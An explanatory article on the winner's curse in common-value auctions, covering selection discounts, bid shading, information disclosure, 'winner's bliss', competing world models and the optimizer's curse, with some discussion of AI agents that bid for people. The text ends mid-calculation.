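# The winner's curse among AI agents with different world models

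## Auctions, uncertain value and why winning can be bad news

The winner's curse is the loss or disappointment of a bidder who wins with the most optimistic estimate of an item's value and didn't allow for that when bidding. It can arise whenever several bidders compete for something whose value none of them knows exactly. Some guess too low and some too high, and the item tends to go to one who guessed too high.

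The idea comes from the oil industry. In the early 1960s, Atlantic Refining bought almost everything it bid on at one sale of drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico, then found that it had overbid. Ed Capen, a former geophysicist at the company, recalled the sale in AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved*. He and two colleagues, Bob Clapp and Bill Campbell, published their explanation in 1971 in "Competitive Bidding in High Risk Situations", which introduced the term "winner's curse".

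### Auction formats

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) describes the four formats that early auction theory dealt with. In an English auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. In a Dutch auction, it starts high and falls until somebody accepts it. The flower auction at Aalsmeer in the Netherlands sells around 20 million flowers a day this way. The other two formats use sealed bids, which rivals cannot see. The highest bidder wins in both, but pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. If the bids are 70, 80 and 90, the winner pays 90 in a first-price auction and 80 in a second-price auction.

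When a government or company takes bids for a service, the lowest bid wins. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020) notes that many firms that collect household waste won the work this way. The winner's curse then affects the contractor who most underestimated the cost.

The payment rule matters even to a bidder who knows what the item is worth to it. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest rival bid, so a bidder's own bid affects only whether it wins. The economist William Vickrey showed in 1961 that the best strategy is then to bid the full value. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so a bidder who bids the full value can never make a profit. It has to bid less, weighing the larger gain from a lower price against the greater risk of losing. This reduction is the strategic markdown. The winner's curse is a separate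 reason to bid low, and an observer who sees only a low bid cannot easily tell which reason explains it.

### Values, signals and world models

An item has a private value when its worth differs between bidders and each bidder knows its own value. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity, where how much one guest would enjoy the evening doesn't depend on how much another would. An item has a common value when it is worth the same to every bidder but none of them knows that worth when they bid. A raw diamond comes close, because the dealers bidding for it all plan to cut it and sell the stones, and none of them knows what the stones will sell for.

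Most items have both common and private value. The amount of gas in a field is the same for every energy company, but the cost of extracting it depends on each company's technology. A company may win the field because it has the cheapest technology, which is good news, or because it has the most optimistic estimate of the gas, which is bad news. It can't tell which from winning alone.

A bidder's signal is its own noisy information about the value, such as what the diamond dealer's inspection turned up or the results of an oil company's seismic tests. The bidder turns its signal into an estimate using a world model, meaning the assumptions and learned relations an agent uses to make predictions from data. Two dealers may disagree because they have different signals, for example if one had an hour with the stone and the other had ten minutes. They may also study the same photographs for the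 same length of time and still disagree because their world models differ, for example if only one of them expects a certain kind of flaw to ruin the cut.

Professionals can disagree widely even when they use the same data. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared spreadsheets that practising analysts had built independently to value the same companies. In all 14 share price comparisons where both analysts had used accounts from the same year, their figures differed by more than 10%. The analysts agreed most often on the risk-free interest rate, which anyone can look up, and least often on the rate for discounting a company's future cash flows, which takes judgement. They may also have had different information beyond the accounts, so their world models may not explain the whole gap.

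### A tract worth 100

Suppose a tract of seabed holds oil worth 100 to whichever company drills it. Five companies estimate its worth at 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. These estimates are right on average, but if companies with higher estimates also bid more, the tract goes to the company that overestimated its worth by 20.

With private values, the same five numbers would be harmless. If five people would get 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 worth of pleasure from the celebrity dinner, the highest bidder has made no error, because the dinner is worth 120 to that person.

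The oil company can overvalue the tracts it wins even if its geologists are unbiased. If the companies bid on five such tracts, each worth 100, and each company makes each of the five estimates once, then every company's estimates average 100. But each company wins only the tract it valued at 120. A company that audits only the tracts it owns will find an overvaluation of 20, even though an audit of all its estimates would find no bias. Capen, Clapp and Campbell had made this claim about oil and gas leases. *On Competitive Bidding*, a 1975 paper in *Operations Research*, confirmed it in a mathematical model and extended it to a much wider range of cases.

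Whether the winner loses money depends on how far below its estimate it bids. The table shows the outcome of a first-price auction for the tract when all five companies bid the same percentage of their estimates.

| Each company bids | Winning bid | Profit the winner expects, trusting its 120 | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of its estimate | 120 | 0 | −20 |
| 90% | 108 | 12 | −8 |
| 80% | 96 | 24 | 4 |
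| 70% | 84 | 36 | 16 |

Lower bids turn the loss into a profit, but the actual profit is still 20 less than expected in every row, because bidding less doesn't correct the estimate. A second-price auction only reduces the loss. If all five companies bid their full estimates, the winner pays 110 and still loses 10. Vickrey's advice to bid the full value is safe only for a bidder who knows that value.

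The name "winner's curse" therefore covers two claims that are easily confused. The first is that the winning estimate is too high on average. This is a statistical fact that holds for careful and careless bidders alike, because the winning estimate is the highest of several noisy ones. The second is that the winner loses money, which happens only if the bids do not allow for this overestimate. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences uses the name for the bad news that winning brings. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, used it for two unhappy outcomes, losing money outright and making a smaller profit than expected, as in the last two rows of the table.

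Thaler also held that the curse cannot occur if all bidders are rational, which is consistent with the statistical fact. A rational bidder's first estimate is still too high when it wins, but the bidder has lowered that estimate before bidding, so on average it neither loses money nor is surprised. It is clearest to reserve "winner's curse" for the mistake and to call the needed correction the selection discount, meaning the amount by which an estimate should fall because it turned out to be the winning one. In the example that amount is 20. It is harder for real bidders to work out because it depends on how many rivals they face and how noisy the estimates are. Bid shading is the general name for bidding below one's estimate, whether as selection discount, strategic markdown or both.

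### Winning as adverse selection

Adverse selection means getting a deal mainly when it is worse than one's own information suggests. For example, if a buyer offers 5,000 for any used car of a given make and age, the owners who accept are mostly those who know their car is worth less. In an auction, the selection comes from the rivals' bids, because a company gets the tract only when every rival thought it was worth less. This happens even when all five companies are equally ignorant of the tract's value and conceal nothing, whereas the car owners know what their cars are worth.

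The argument needs only a little notation. Let V be the true value of the tract, and let x₁ and x₂ be the signals of two companies, each equal to V plus an independent error that averages zero. Suppose that company 1, going by its own signal alone, would put the tract at x₁. If the company with the higher signal also bids more, company 1 wins exactly when x₂ is below x₁. On hearing that it has won, it should therefore expect the tract to be worth

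E[V | x₁, x₂ < x₁] < x₁

where E[V | …] stands for the expected value of V given whatever follows the bar. The rival's lower signal is evidence about V that company 1 did not have when it made its estimate, and it points downwards. Company 1 can take this into account before it bids, by asking what the tract would be worth in the event that it won. That is the only event that matters for the size of its bid, because a losing bid costs nothing. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) has a compact phrase for what a bidder must allow for here: "the adverse selection implicit in winning".

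Winning is bad news on average, but not every time. If the five companies had valued the tract at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, the winner's estimate would have been the closest to the true value, and the winner would have profited at any price up to that estimate. A bidder cannot tell from its own signal whether winning would be good or bad news.

In an English auction, the company at 120 can watch its rivals drop out and revise its estimate as the price climbs. It can't do this with sealed bids or in a Dutch auction, where the first bid ends the sale. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the extra information in an English auction lessens the winner's curse and makes bidders bolder, so under fairly general assumptions the seller can expect at least as much revenue as from the other formats. Publishing an expert appraisal before the sale has a similar effect.

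### Agents that bid for other people

An advertiser who wants space on web pages typically gives an automated agent a goal and some limits, such as a minimum return on each dollar spent, and the agent does the bidding. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) examines this arrangement, known as autobidding. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) cites an estimate that such agents manage more than 80% of online advertising traffic. One of the best-known services is Google's Smart Bidding, which *About Smart Bidding* describes as using AI in every auction to pursue conversions, meaning sales or other actions that the advertiser wants.

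Much of an advertising slot's value is private to each bidder, since a visitor looking for shoes is worth more to a shoe shop than to a bank. But whether the visitor is a person or a bot matters to every bidder.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have widened the range of things an agent can buy and sell. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic had its Claude models trade the belongings of 69 employees for a week. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, without going back to the owners for approval. The choice of model affected the price. In parallel runs of the market, the same broken bicycle sold for $65 when a larger model acted for the seller and for $38 when a smaller one did. That gap may reflect bargaining skill more than differences in how the models valued the bicycle.

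Whoever loses money on an agent's wrong estimate often has little control over how the agent reached it. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) observes that a company running a vendor's bidding agent can read the agent's reasoning but cannot replace it. Different models can also give very different answers to the same question. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave seven language models from different developers the same 1,946 transcripts of companies' earnings calls and asked for scores on thirteen measures, such as optimism of tone and exposure to political risk. The rank correlation between two models' scores averaged only 0.52, where 1 means they ranked the calls identically and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. Only about a third of the variation in scores came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on. Another third came from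 some models scoring consistently higher than others, and the rest came from models reacting differently to particular transcripts. Newer and stronger models disagreed less, but the disagreement did not disappear.

Those scores bear on bidding only indirectly because they are not prices. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) comes closer to an actual purchase. It offered the same eight products to shopping agents built on three different models, and the products' market shares would have differed greatly depending on the model. AI agents also build company valuations like those that Lu and colleagues collected from analysts. All 24 agents tested were better at constructing the spreadsheet than at the financial judgement behind it, which is where the human analysts disagreed most.

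Models also make many of the same mistakes. On one set of test questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and more accurate models had more errors in common. Comparing bids does not reveal a shared error. If all five estimates of the oil tract were 20 higher, so that they ran from 100 to 140, the winner's would be 40 too high, but its lead over its rivals could account for only 20 of that error.

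How much should a bidder lower its estimate to account for winning? Is a rival's lower bid still bad news if the rival saw the same data but interpreted it through a different model, perhaps a worse one? And do people, firms and AI agents actually make this adjustment, both in auctions and in the task markets, negotiations, contests and trading where getting the deal can be just as informative?

Good bids alone don't show whether an agent understands the winner's curse. One agent might set its bid by working out what winning would imply about its estimate. Another might have learned from repeated losses to bid 70% of its estimate, with no representation of its rivals. The two may bid identically while conditions stay the same. If the number of rivals doubles, only the agent that reasons about winning has grounds to change its bid before it starts losing money.

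## How large a discount winning calls for

*Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel and Levin, 2001) uses a setting simple enough to yield an exact formula for the selection discount. An item is worth V to each of n bidders. Each bidder's signal is drawn independently and is equally likely to fall anywhere between V − ε and V + ε. V is equally likely to fall anywhere in a wide range. Every bidder knows n and ε but sees only its own signal. If a tract of seabed is worth 100 and ε is 20, the bidders' signals fall between 80 and 120.

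### The selection discount

Take a bidder with signal x. Before it learns anything about its rivals, V is equally likely to lie anywhere between x − ε and x + ε, so its best estimate is x. Now suppose it learns that x is the highest of the n signals. If the true value were v, the chance that any one rival's signal fell below x would be

u = (x − v + ε) / 2ε

At the lowest possible value, v = x − ε, this chance is 1, because no rival could have a signal above x. At the highest, v = x + ε, it is 0. The chance that all n − 1 rivals fell below x is u multiplied by itself n − 1 times, or uⁿ⁻¹. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, weights each possible value by this chance, so low values now count for more than high ones. Under these weights u averages n/(n+1). Since v = x + ε − 2εu, the expected value is

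E[V | x is the highest of n signals] = x − ε(n−1)/(n+1)

The amount after the minus sign is the selection discount. With ε = 20, it is 6.7 for two bidders, 12 for four and 15 for seven. The discount never exceeds ε, however many bidders there are.

The formula holds away from the ends of the range of possible values. A bidder whose signal lies within ε of the lowest possible value can already rule out some of the low values, so it needs a different calculation.

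For five bidders the formula gives a discount of 13.3. The five companies that valued a tract at 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 needed a discount of 20 because their estimates were fixed, with one at the very top of the range. When estimates are random, the highest of five is usually somewhat below the top, and on average it is 13.3 too high.

Evenly spread signals are a simplifying assumption, and real errors may follow another pattern. As long as the errors are independent and the bidder has no prior reason to favour one value over another, the discount equals the average size of the highest of n errors. For errors on a bell curve with the same standard deviation (11.5), that is 11.9 with four bidders and 15.6 with seven, almost the same as with evenly spread errors. With a hundred bidders it is 29 instead of 19.6, because a bell curve allows occasional very large errors. An agent with a handful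 of rivals therefore needs only a rough idea of how its errors are distributed, but one with a hundred rivals needs to know how often it makes extreme errors.

### What to bid

A bidder that took off only the selection discount in a first-price auction would break even on average. To make a profit it has to bid less, and how much less depends on what its rivals do. Economists look for an equilibrium, a set of bidding rules from which no bidder can gain by departing alone. Kagel and Levin credit the economist Robert Wilson with the first such solution for common-value auctions, in 1977. For bidders who care only about their average profit, the equilibrium bid in this setting is

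b(x) = x − ε + [2ε/(n+1)] · exp(−n(x − L − ε)/2ε)

where L is the lowest value the item could have. The last term matters only near the bottom of the range. If four companies know that no tract is worth less than 50, it adds 8 to the bid of a company with a signal of 70, but only 0.4 at a signal of 100. Elsewhere the bid is close to x − ε.

Subtracting the selection discount from this total leaves a strategic markdown of 2ε/(n+1). The table shows the selection discount, the strategic markdown and the equilibrium bids for ε = 20.

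| Bidders | Selection discount | Strategic markdown | First-price bid | Second-price bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7 | 13.3 | x − 20 | x |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | x − 20 | x − 10 |
| 7 | 15 | 5 | x − 20 | x − 14.3 |

The selection discount rises with the number of bidders because the highest of many signals tends to lie further above V than the highest of a few. The strategic markdown falls because a lower bid saves money only if it still wins, and the average gap between the two highest signals shrinks from 13.3 with two bidders to 5 with seven. Kagel and Levin point out that the shading needed just to avoid a loss is 60% of the total with four bidders and 75% with seven.

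In this setting the two changes cancel exactly, so the first-price bid stays at x − 20 regardless of the number of rivals. Doubling the number of rivals would not reveal whether an agent had only learned to subtract 20 from its signal. A second-price auction is a better test because the correct bid falls as the number of rivals grows.

The second-price bid comes from a different calculation, because shading can't lower the price. A small change in a bid matters only if the best rival's bid is almost the same, so the bidder should work out what the item would be worth if that rival had exactly the same signal. Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Supplement to "Level-k Auctions"*, derive the answer:

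b(x) = x − ε(n−2)/n

With two bidders, no discount is needed, because if both have the signal x, the true value is as likely to be above x as below it. On average, the winner's signal is still 6.7 too high, but the winner makes a profit because it pays its rival's lower bid.

Four companies bidding for a tract worth 100 will on average have signals of 88, 96, 104 and 112. The company with the 112 signal subtracts its selection discount of 12 and correctly estimates the tract's value at 100. In a first-price auction it bids 92 and makes 8. In a second-price auction it pays the runner-up's bid of 94 and makes 6.

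With a hundred companies, the winner of a first-price auction would make only 0.4 on average, and the price would be a far better guide to the tract's worth than any one company's signal. Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, explain why a price can carry more information than the winner had. The winning bid puts an upper limit on every loser's estimate, which provides a lot of evidence when there are many losers.

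### How open bidding and published information change the price

Suppose the same four companies take part in an English auction. The company with signal 88 leaves when the price reaches 88, which is what the tract would be worth if all the others had the same signal. The others now know the lowest signal. If a company with signal x assumes it has the highest, it can treat every value of V between x − 20 and 88 + 20 as equally likely, so its estimate is the midpoint, (x + 88)/2. The company with signal 96 leaves at 92, and the one with signal 104 leaves at 96. The company with signal 112 pays 96 and makes a profit of 4, half of what it made in the first-price auction.

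The runner-up would have bid only 84 in a first-price auction, but it can safely go to 96 after seeing where the lowest bidder dropped out. The winner's own signal is no better than before.

Milgrom and Weber proved that this ranking of prices holds far more generally. In their model, an item's value to a bidder can depend on that bidder's signal, on rivals' signals and on facts that nobody has observed. The model includes private values and common values as special cases, and it also covers items such as a painting that the buyer will enjoy for some years and then resell. The bidders are alike except for their signals, and they care only about average profit. The main assumption is that signals and values are affiliated, which roughly means that when one of them is high, the others are more likely to be high too. For example, if one company's seismic tests look good, the other companies'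 tests probably look good too.

Under these assumptions, the English auction brings the highest average price, followed by the second-price auction and then the first-price auction, though ties are possible. Milgrom and Weber suggest that this may explain why, by one estimate they cite, at least 75% of the world's auctions use rising bids. Publishing information helps the seller or at least does no harm in all three formats, and no policy of selective reporting does better than publishing everything. If the seller released only favourable appraisals, for example, sensible bidders would take silence as a bad sign.

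Kagel and Levin explain why publishing unbiased information should raise the price. Each bidder sets its bid on the assumption that it has the highest signal. That assumption is wrong for every bidder but one, and the item is worth more on average than those bidders supposed. Published information therefore tends to be good news for the losing bidders, who raise their bids. The bidder with the highest signal was right about its position, so its estimate doesn't change on average, but it has to bid more to stay ahead.

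Which auction format raises the most revenue depends on the assumptions about bidders. If bidders dislike risk, a first-price auction can raise more than a second-price one. If bidders ignore the selection discount, publishing information can lower the price, because it corrects the would-be winner's overestimate.

### Bidding against a better-informed rival

So far every company's signal has been equally accurate. *Competitive bidding and proprietary information* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans, Milgrom and Weber, 1983) covers an auction in which one bidder knows exactly what the item is worth and the other knows only what is public. The less-informed bidder makes no profit on average.

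Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, in *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures*, give a version that is easy to check. The item's value is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale of 0 to 100. In equilibrium, the informed bidder bids half the value, and the uninformed bidder picks a bid at random between 0 and 50. If the uninformed bidder bids 30, it wins when the informed bidder has bid less than 30, so the value is below 60. Such items are worth 30 on average, so the uninformed bidder breaks even, as it would with any other bid between 0 and 50. On average, the informed bidder makes 16.7 and the seller receives 33.3.

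The uninformed bidder has to bid unpredictably. If it always bid 50, the item's average value, the informed bidder would bid slightly more whenever the value was above 50 and let it win otherwise. The uninformed bidder would then win half the time, pay 50 for items worth 25 on average, and lose an average of 12.5 per auction. No fixed discount would make it a profit either, because an informed rival that knew the discount could outbid it whenever the item was worth more than its bid.

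Whether an agent with a worse valuation model than its rival should bid depends mainly on whether it knows anything the rival doesn't. Milgrom and Weber proved a related result for second-price auctions with a common value. An additional bidder whose estimate rests only on information that an existing bidder already has can't profit on average while the others keep to their equilibrium bids. Such an agent should stay out if preparing a bid costs anything.

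A worse model doesn't necessarily put an agent in that position. Suppose two bidders share one accurate estimate and a third has a rougher estimate based on independent evidence. Milgrom and Weber note that in a first-price auction the two accurate bidders must make zero profit, because they compete away each other's advantage, while the third may make some. They conclude that profit depends more on how private a bidder's information is than on how accurate it is. On this account, two agents that run the same excellent model on the same public data would earn nothing from it, while an agent with a cruder model and its own inspection report might earn something.

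Kagel and Levin describe auctions in which an insider knows the item's value, but the outsiders have signals that the insider can't see. Their model predicts that the seller earns more on average with an insider than when all bidders are equally informed. But when the outsiders have no private information, an insider lowers the seller's average revenue.

It also matters whether rivals know who is better informed. In *The value of information in a sealed-bid auction* (1982), Milgrom and Weber found that the better-informed bidder gains from gathering more information, and gains more by doing so openly. A plausible reason is that rivals who know about the advantage bid more cautiously. A less-informed bidder that can observe some of its rival's information does better to keep this secret.

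### When winning is neutral or good news

With purely private values, the selection discount is zero because each bidder already knows what the item is worth to it. In a first-price auction, a bidder still needs to apply the strategic markdown.

Winning can even be a reason for a bidder to raise its estimate of the item's value. *Winner's bliss* (Echenique and Ho, 2026) studies auctions in which information that raises the item's value to one bidder lowers it to the others. Suppose an oil company and a gas company bid for a tract without knowing which fuel lies beneath it. If the gas company bids low, its survey probably found evidence against gas, which makes oil more likely, so the oil company should raise its estimate if it wins. The paper's other example is an auction for a stock between an investor who wants fast-growing companies and one who wants cheap, established ones, where neither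 knows for certain which type the stock is.

Echenique and Ho give an example in which two bidders compete for an item that is worth, to each bidder, twice its own signal minus its rival's. Suppose each signal is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. A bidder with a signal of 80 would at first expect its rival's to be 50 and value the item at 110. If the bidder with the higher signal wins, winning means the rival's signal is below 80 and averages 40, which raises the item's expected value to 120.

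In a second-price auction, the bidder should again bid what the item would be worth if its rival had the same signal, which here is 80, not 120. A bidder with a signal of 20 would estimate the item's value at −10 from its own signal alone and might stay out, yet its equilibrium bid is 20. A bidder that goes only by its own signal can therefore bid too high or too low, depending on the signal.

Echenique and Ho find that when the signals are affiliated, an English auction brings the seller no more revenue than a second-price auction, which reverses Milgrom and Weber's ranking. When the signals are independent, all the standard formats bring the same revenue on average.

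Few real auctions are likely to be so clear-cut. The oil company and the gas company would both want the tract to hold a lot of fuel of some kind, so good news for one on that point is good news for the other. *The Winner's Bliss in Common-Value Auctions under Horizontal Differentiation* (Chen, Nguyen and Shum, 2026) models a mixture of shared and opposing interests. In its leading example, a cosmetics brand wants to show an advertisement to women, a beer brand wants to show one to men, and neither is sure of the web user's gender. More generally, each bidder knows which type of user it wants but not which type its rival wants. Winning is bad news if the chance that they want the same type is above one half, and good news if it is below.

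For example, a bidder's own signal might imply a 35% chance that the user is the type it wants. If the bidder thinks there is a one in four chance that its rival wants the same type, winning should raise its estimate to 45%. If it thinks the chance is three in four, winning should lower its estimate to 25%, even though its data about the user are the same in both cases.

In this model, publishing information can also lower the seller's revenue. Suppose each bidder values a user of the right type at a dollar, and there is a one in four chance that both bidders want the same type. Telling both of them the user's type would cut average revenue from 46 cents to 12.5 cents, because often only one bidder would still want the slot. Disclosure lowers revenue whenever the chance of shared preferences is below three quarters, even when it is above one half and winning is therefore bad news.

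### What a bidder needs to know, and what mistakes cost

To work out its discount, a bidder needs to know several things that it can't learn from its own signal. The table shows how a mistake about each one affects its profit. Unless otherwise noted, each row assumes a common value, ε = 20, four bidders and rivals who bid correctly. Profits are averages per auction, including auctions the bidder loses. Under these assumptions, a bidder that makes no mistake earns 2.00 in a first-price auction and 1.50 in a second-price auction.

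| What the bidder must know | Mistake | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| How large its errors are | It thinks ε is 10 and bids x − 10 in a first-price auction | Profit falls from 2.00 to 0.72 |
| How large its errors are | It thinks ε is 30 and bids x − 30 in a first-price auction | Profit falls from 2.00 to 1.27 |
| How many rivals it has | All of seven bidders think there are only four, in a second-price auction | The winner's average profit falls from 4.3 to 0 |
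| Whether the value is common or private | All four treat a common value as private and bid x − 10 in a first-price auction | The winner loses 2 on average instead of making 8 |
| How its rivals bid | Its rivals bid their full signals in a second-price auction and it does the same | It loses 1.00, when the best reply would earn 0.20 |
| What its rivals know | It always bids the average value of 50 against one fully informed rival | It loses 12.5, when bidding at random would break even |
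| Whether a rival's good news is good or bad for it | It mistakes a rival with different tastes for one that probably shares them | It lowers its estimate from 35% to 25% when it should raise it to 45% |

Overconfidence reduces profit more than excessive caution in this example. The bidder that thinks its errors are half their true size wins about half of all auctions, twice its fair share, but makes only 1.4 per win. The bidder that thinks its errors are 1.5 times their true size wins 8% of auctions but makes 16 per win. If agents were judged by how many deals they close, the most overconfident would look best.

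Rivals who ignore the selection discount reduce the profits even of a bidder who applies it. Crawford and Iriberri's formulas imply that if three rivals bid their full signals in a second-price auction, the best reply is to bid x − 13.3 instead of the usual x − 10. That earns 0.20 per auction, compared with 1.50 when the rivals bid correctly. Keeping to x − 10 would earn 0.16, so adjusting to the rivals' overbidding recovers little of the lost profit.

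When a bidder doesn't know how many rivals it has, winning is evidence that it has few, because a bid is more likely to win against two rivals than against ten. With fewer rivals, having the highest estimate is weaker evidence that the bidder overestimated the item's value. An agent that bids in many auctions could learn the usual number of rivals from past sales if the seller publishes it. The size of its own errors is harder to learn if it discovers the true value only of the items it wins, because those are a biased sample.

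## Different information and different models of the world

The selection discount rests on an argument that the formulas leave unstated:

- A rival's estimate contains information that the winner lacks.
- The rival's bid rises with its estimate.
- Winning shows that the rival's bid was lower than the winner's.
- The winner should therefore lower its own estimate.

The winner of an auction can be sure only that the rival bid less. The lower bid may reflect information the winner lacks, depending on why the two disagreed. Auction theory usually assumes a common prior, meaning that all agents start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have observed. If two agents with a common prior disagree, at least one must have seen something the other hasn't.

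### When a rival's bid carries information

Suppose an asset pays 100 if the next toss of a coin lands heads. Two bidders regard every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, and each privately sees one earlier toss. A bidder who sees heads puts the chance of another head at two thirds, so it values the asset at 66.7. A bidder who sees tails values it at 33.3.

A bidder that saw heads thinks there is a one-in-three chance that its rival saw tails, in which case the bidder is sure to win. If the rival also saw heads, they bid the same and a random draw decides. When the bidder wins, its rival is therefore equally likely to have seen heads or tails. The asset is worth 75 after two heads and 50 after one of each, so the winner should value it at 62.5. Before learning that it had won, the bidder would have valued the asset at 66.7, so the selection discount is 4.2.

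Now suppose that both bidders see the same toss, which lands heads, but the second is convinced that the coin is nearly fair. It values the asset at 52 and loses. If the first bidder knew its rival's assumptions, it could have worked out that figure in advance. If it didn't, it can learn something about the rival from the low bid, but nothing about the coin. A winner who trusts its own assumptions has no reason to change its valuation of 66.7, even though the asset is worth only 50 if the coin is fair.

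A bidder often can't tell which kind of rival it faces. Suppose it thinks the two kinds are equally likely. The rival with the separate toss is harder to beat, so if the bidder wins, the probability that it faced that rival falls from 50% to 40%, and its estimate should fall from 66.7 to 65.

### Competing models

Montiel Olea, Ortoleva and colleagues (2021), in *Competing Models*, study an auction in which all bidders have the same data and differ only in their models. The asset is worth

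M − (a − y)²

to its owner, where M is a known amount, y is an unknown quantity and a is an action that the owner chooses. An advertising slot is one example, because its worth depends on how well the advertiser can match the advertisement to the customer. The owner's best action is its forecast of y, so each bidder values the asset at M minus the squared error it expects to make. In a second-price auction each bids that value, and the bidder with the most confidence in its own forecasts wins. The asset doesn't have a pure common value, since a better forecaster would get more out of it.

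The bidders agree that y is a weighted sum of some variables plus random noise, but disagree about which variables matter. Each estimates the weights from the same observations using Bayes' rule. The squared error a bidder expects then has two parts:

expected loss = E[σ² | data] + tr(Var[β | data] · E[xx′])

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, β stands for the weights and x for the variables the bidder uses, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first part measures model fit, because a bidder has to treat as noise whatever its variables can't explain. The second part is estimation uncertainty. If the variables are independent and each has variance 1, it is the sum of the bidder's uncertainty about each weight.

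A bidder who was certain of y from the start would always bid M, even if wrong. To exclude such cases, Montiel Olea and colleagues assume that all bidders would expect the same loss if they had no data.

Two forecasters illustrate the contest. Dr. A thinks that only one variable matters, while Dr. B uses a hundred, and all hundred do matter. After five observations, Dr. A has a fair idea of the weight on her one variable, while Dr. B has learned little about most of her weights. Dr. A is therefore more confident and wins the contest, even though her model is wrong.

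For example, suppose M is 10, every variable is either +1 or −1, and both doctors are certain that the noise has a variance of 1. Dr. A starts with a variance of 3 for her one weight, and Dr. B with 0.03 for each of her hundred. Without data, both expect a loss of 4 and would bid 6. Five well-spread observations reduce Dr. A's uncertainty from 3 to 0.19 but Dr. B's only from 3 to 2.89, so Dr. A bids 8.81 and Dr. B bids 6.11. Dr. A wins, pays 6.11 and expects a profit of 2.70. But if Dr. B's assumptions are correct, Dr. A's squared error averages 4.65, so the asset is worth only 5.35 to her and she loses 0.76.

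Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that with a single observation, and under certain assumptions about the priors, a one-variable model always wins if each variable has a bidder who uses only that variable. They also simulated auctions with six variables, of which five mattered, and 63 bidders, one for each possible combination of variables. Small models won when data were scarce, and larger but still incomplete models won as the data grew. As the number of observations rose to 50, the correct model won more often, but the model that also included the useless sixth variable kept winning some of the time.

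With enough data, models that omit relevant variables stop winning the auction. Every bidder's estimation uncertainty shrinks towards zero, so the winner depends on how well each model fits the data, and a model that omits a relevant variable fits worse because it treats that variable's effect as noise. Including a useless variable reduces a bidder's confidence less. It adds a little estimation uncertainty, but it also appears to explain a little of the noise by chance. Both effects shrink at the same rate, so a model with useless variables can still beat the correct one however much data the bidders have. Statisticians often guard against such models with the Akaike information criterion, which penalises each extra variable. With uninformative priors and a large sample, the auction selects models much as that criterion would with half the penalty.

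More data don't eliminate the simple model if everyone is certain how large the noise is. Dr. A's errors would soon be too large for noise with a variance of 1 to explain, but her certainty would keep her from concluding this, so she would go on winning. Simple models also have an advantage when agents bid before they see the data, because a bidder with fewer weights to estimate expects to learn them faster. In the published version, Montiel Olea and colleagues apply their results to new industries, where they expect a disproportionate share of entrepreneurs and investors to rely on simple models.

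According to Montiel Olea and colleagues, this auction has no winner's curse because winning doesn't change what the winner believes about y. Dr. A already has all of Dr. B's data, and Dr. B's lower bid reflects a model that Dr. A rejects. If each bidder has a private dataset, the curse returns, and the winner has to consider whether its model fits well or its sample is unrepresentative.

Dr. A's mistake also differs from the winner's curse in how she could correct it. She would do better to test her forecasts on new data than to apply a discount based on the number of rivals. That discount wouldn't reliably fix the mistake, because the number of rivals doesn't determine how far she has underestimated her error. Testing might even support using a simple model, since leaving out variables can improve forecasts when there are too few data to estimate their weights.

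### Overoptimism without a rival

Picking the best of several options can produce overoptimism even without an auction. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, shows that agents with different priors tend to overestimate their chances of success. An agent chooses the action it thinks most likely to succeed, and it is more likely to have overestimated that action's chances than to have underestimated them.

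Suppose two projects each have a 50% chance of success, and each person is equally likely to put a project's chance at 40% or 60%. Three quarters of people will rate at least one project at 60% and choose it. On average, people will give their chosen project a 55% chance of success. With five projects to choose from, the average would be 59%. Even if each person reasons perfectly from their own prior, an outsider would find them too optimistic as a group. Van den Steen shows that the same mechanism leads agents to believe disproportionately that they will outperform others.

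More data may make this kind of overconfidence worse. Van den Steen (2011), in *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents*, finds that agents with differing priors give too much weight to information whose precision they overestimate. They therefore overestimate the precision of their final estimate, and this overestimation tends to increase as they get more data.

*Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for a related effect, the optimizer's curse, which the pair had named in a 2006 paper. A decision maker estimates the value of three options, with unbiased errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and picks the option with the highest estimate. If the options are equally good, the chosen one is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average. If their true values are 1 apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time, but the chosen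 option is still worth 0.54 less than its estimate on average. The original paper gave this last figure as 0.22 because of an error in its simulation.

People seem to overlook that overestimating an option makes them more likely to choose it. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* reports four studies in which students and managers behaved as if they didn't realise this.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, the value the decision maker would have expected beforehand. Noisier estimates should shrink more. If the prior is right, the chosen option is worth its adjusted estimate on average, however many options there were.

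A bidder needs to shrink its estimate too, but that doesn't replace the selection discount. *Bayesian Estimation in Common-Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, an online tutorial, treats them as separate steps. In its example, six bidders know that items like this one are worth 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and their signals have errors with a standard deviation of 15. A bidder with a signal of 130 should first reduce its estimate to

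(225 × 100 + 400 × 130) / 625 = 119.2

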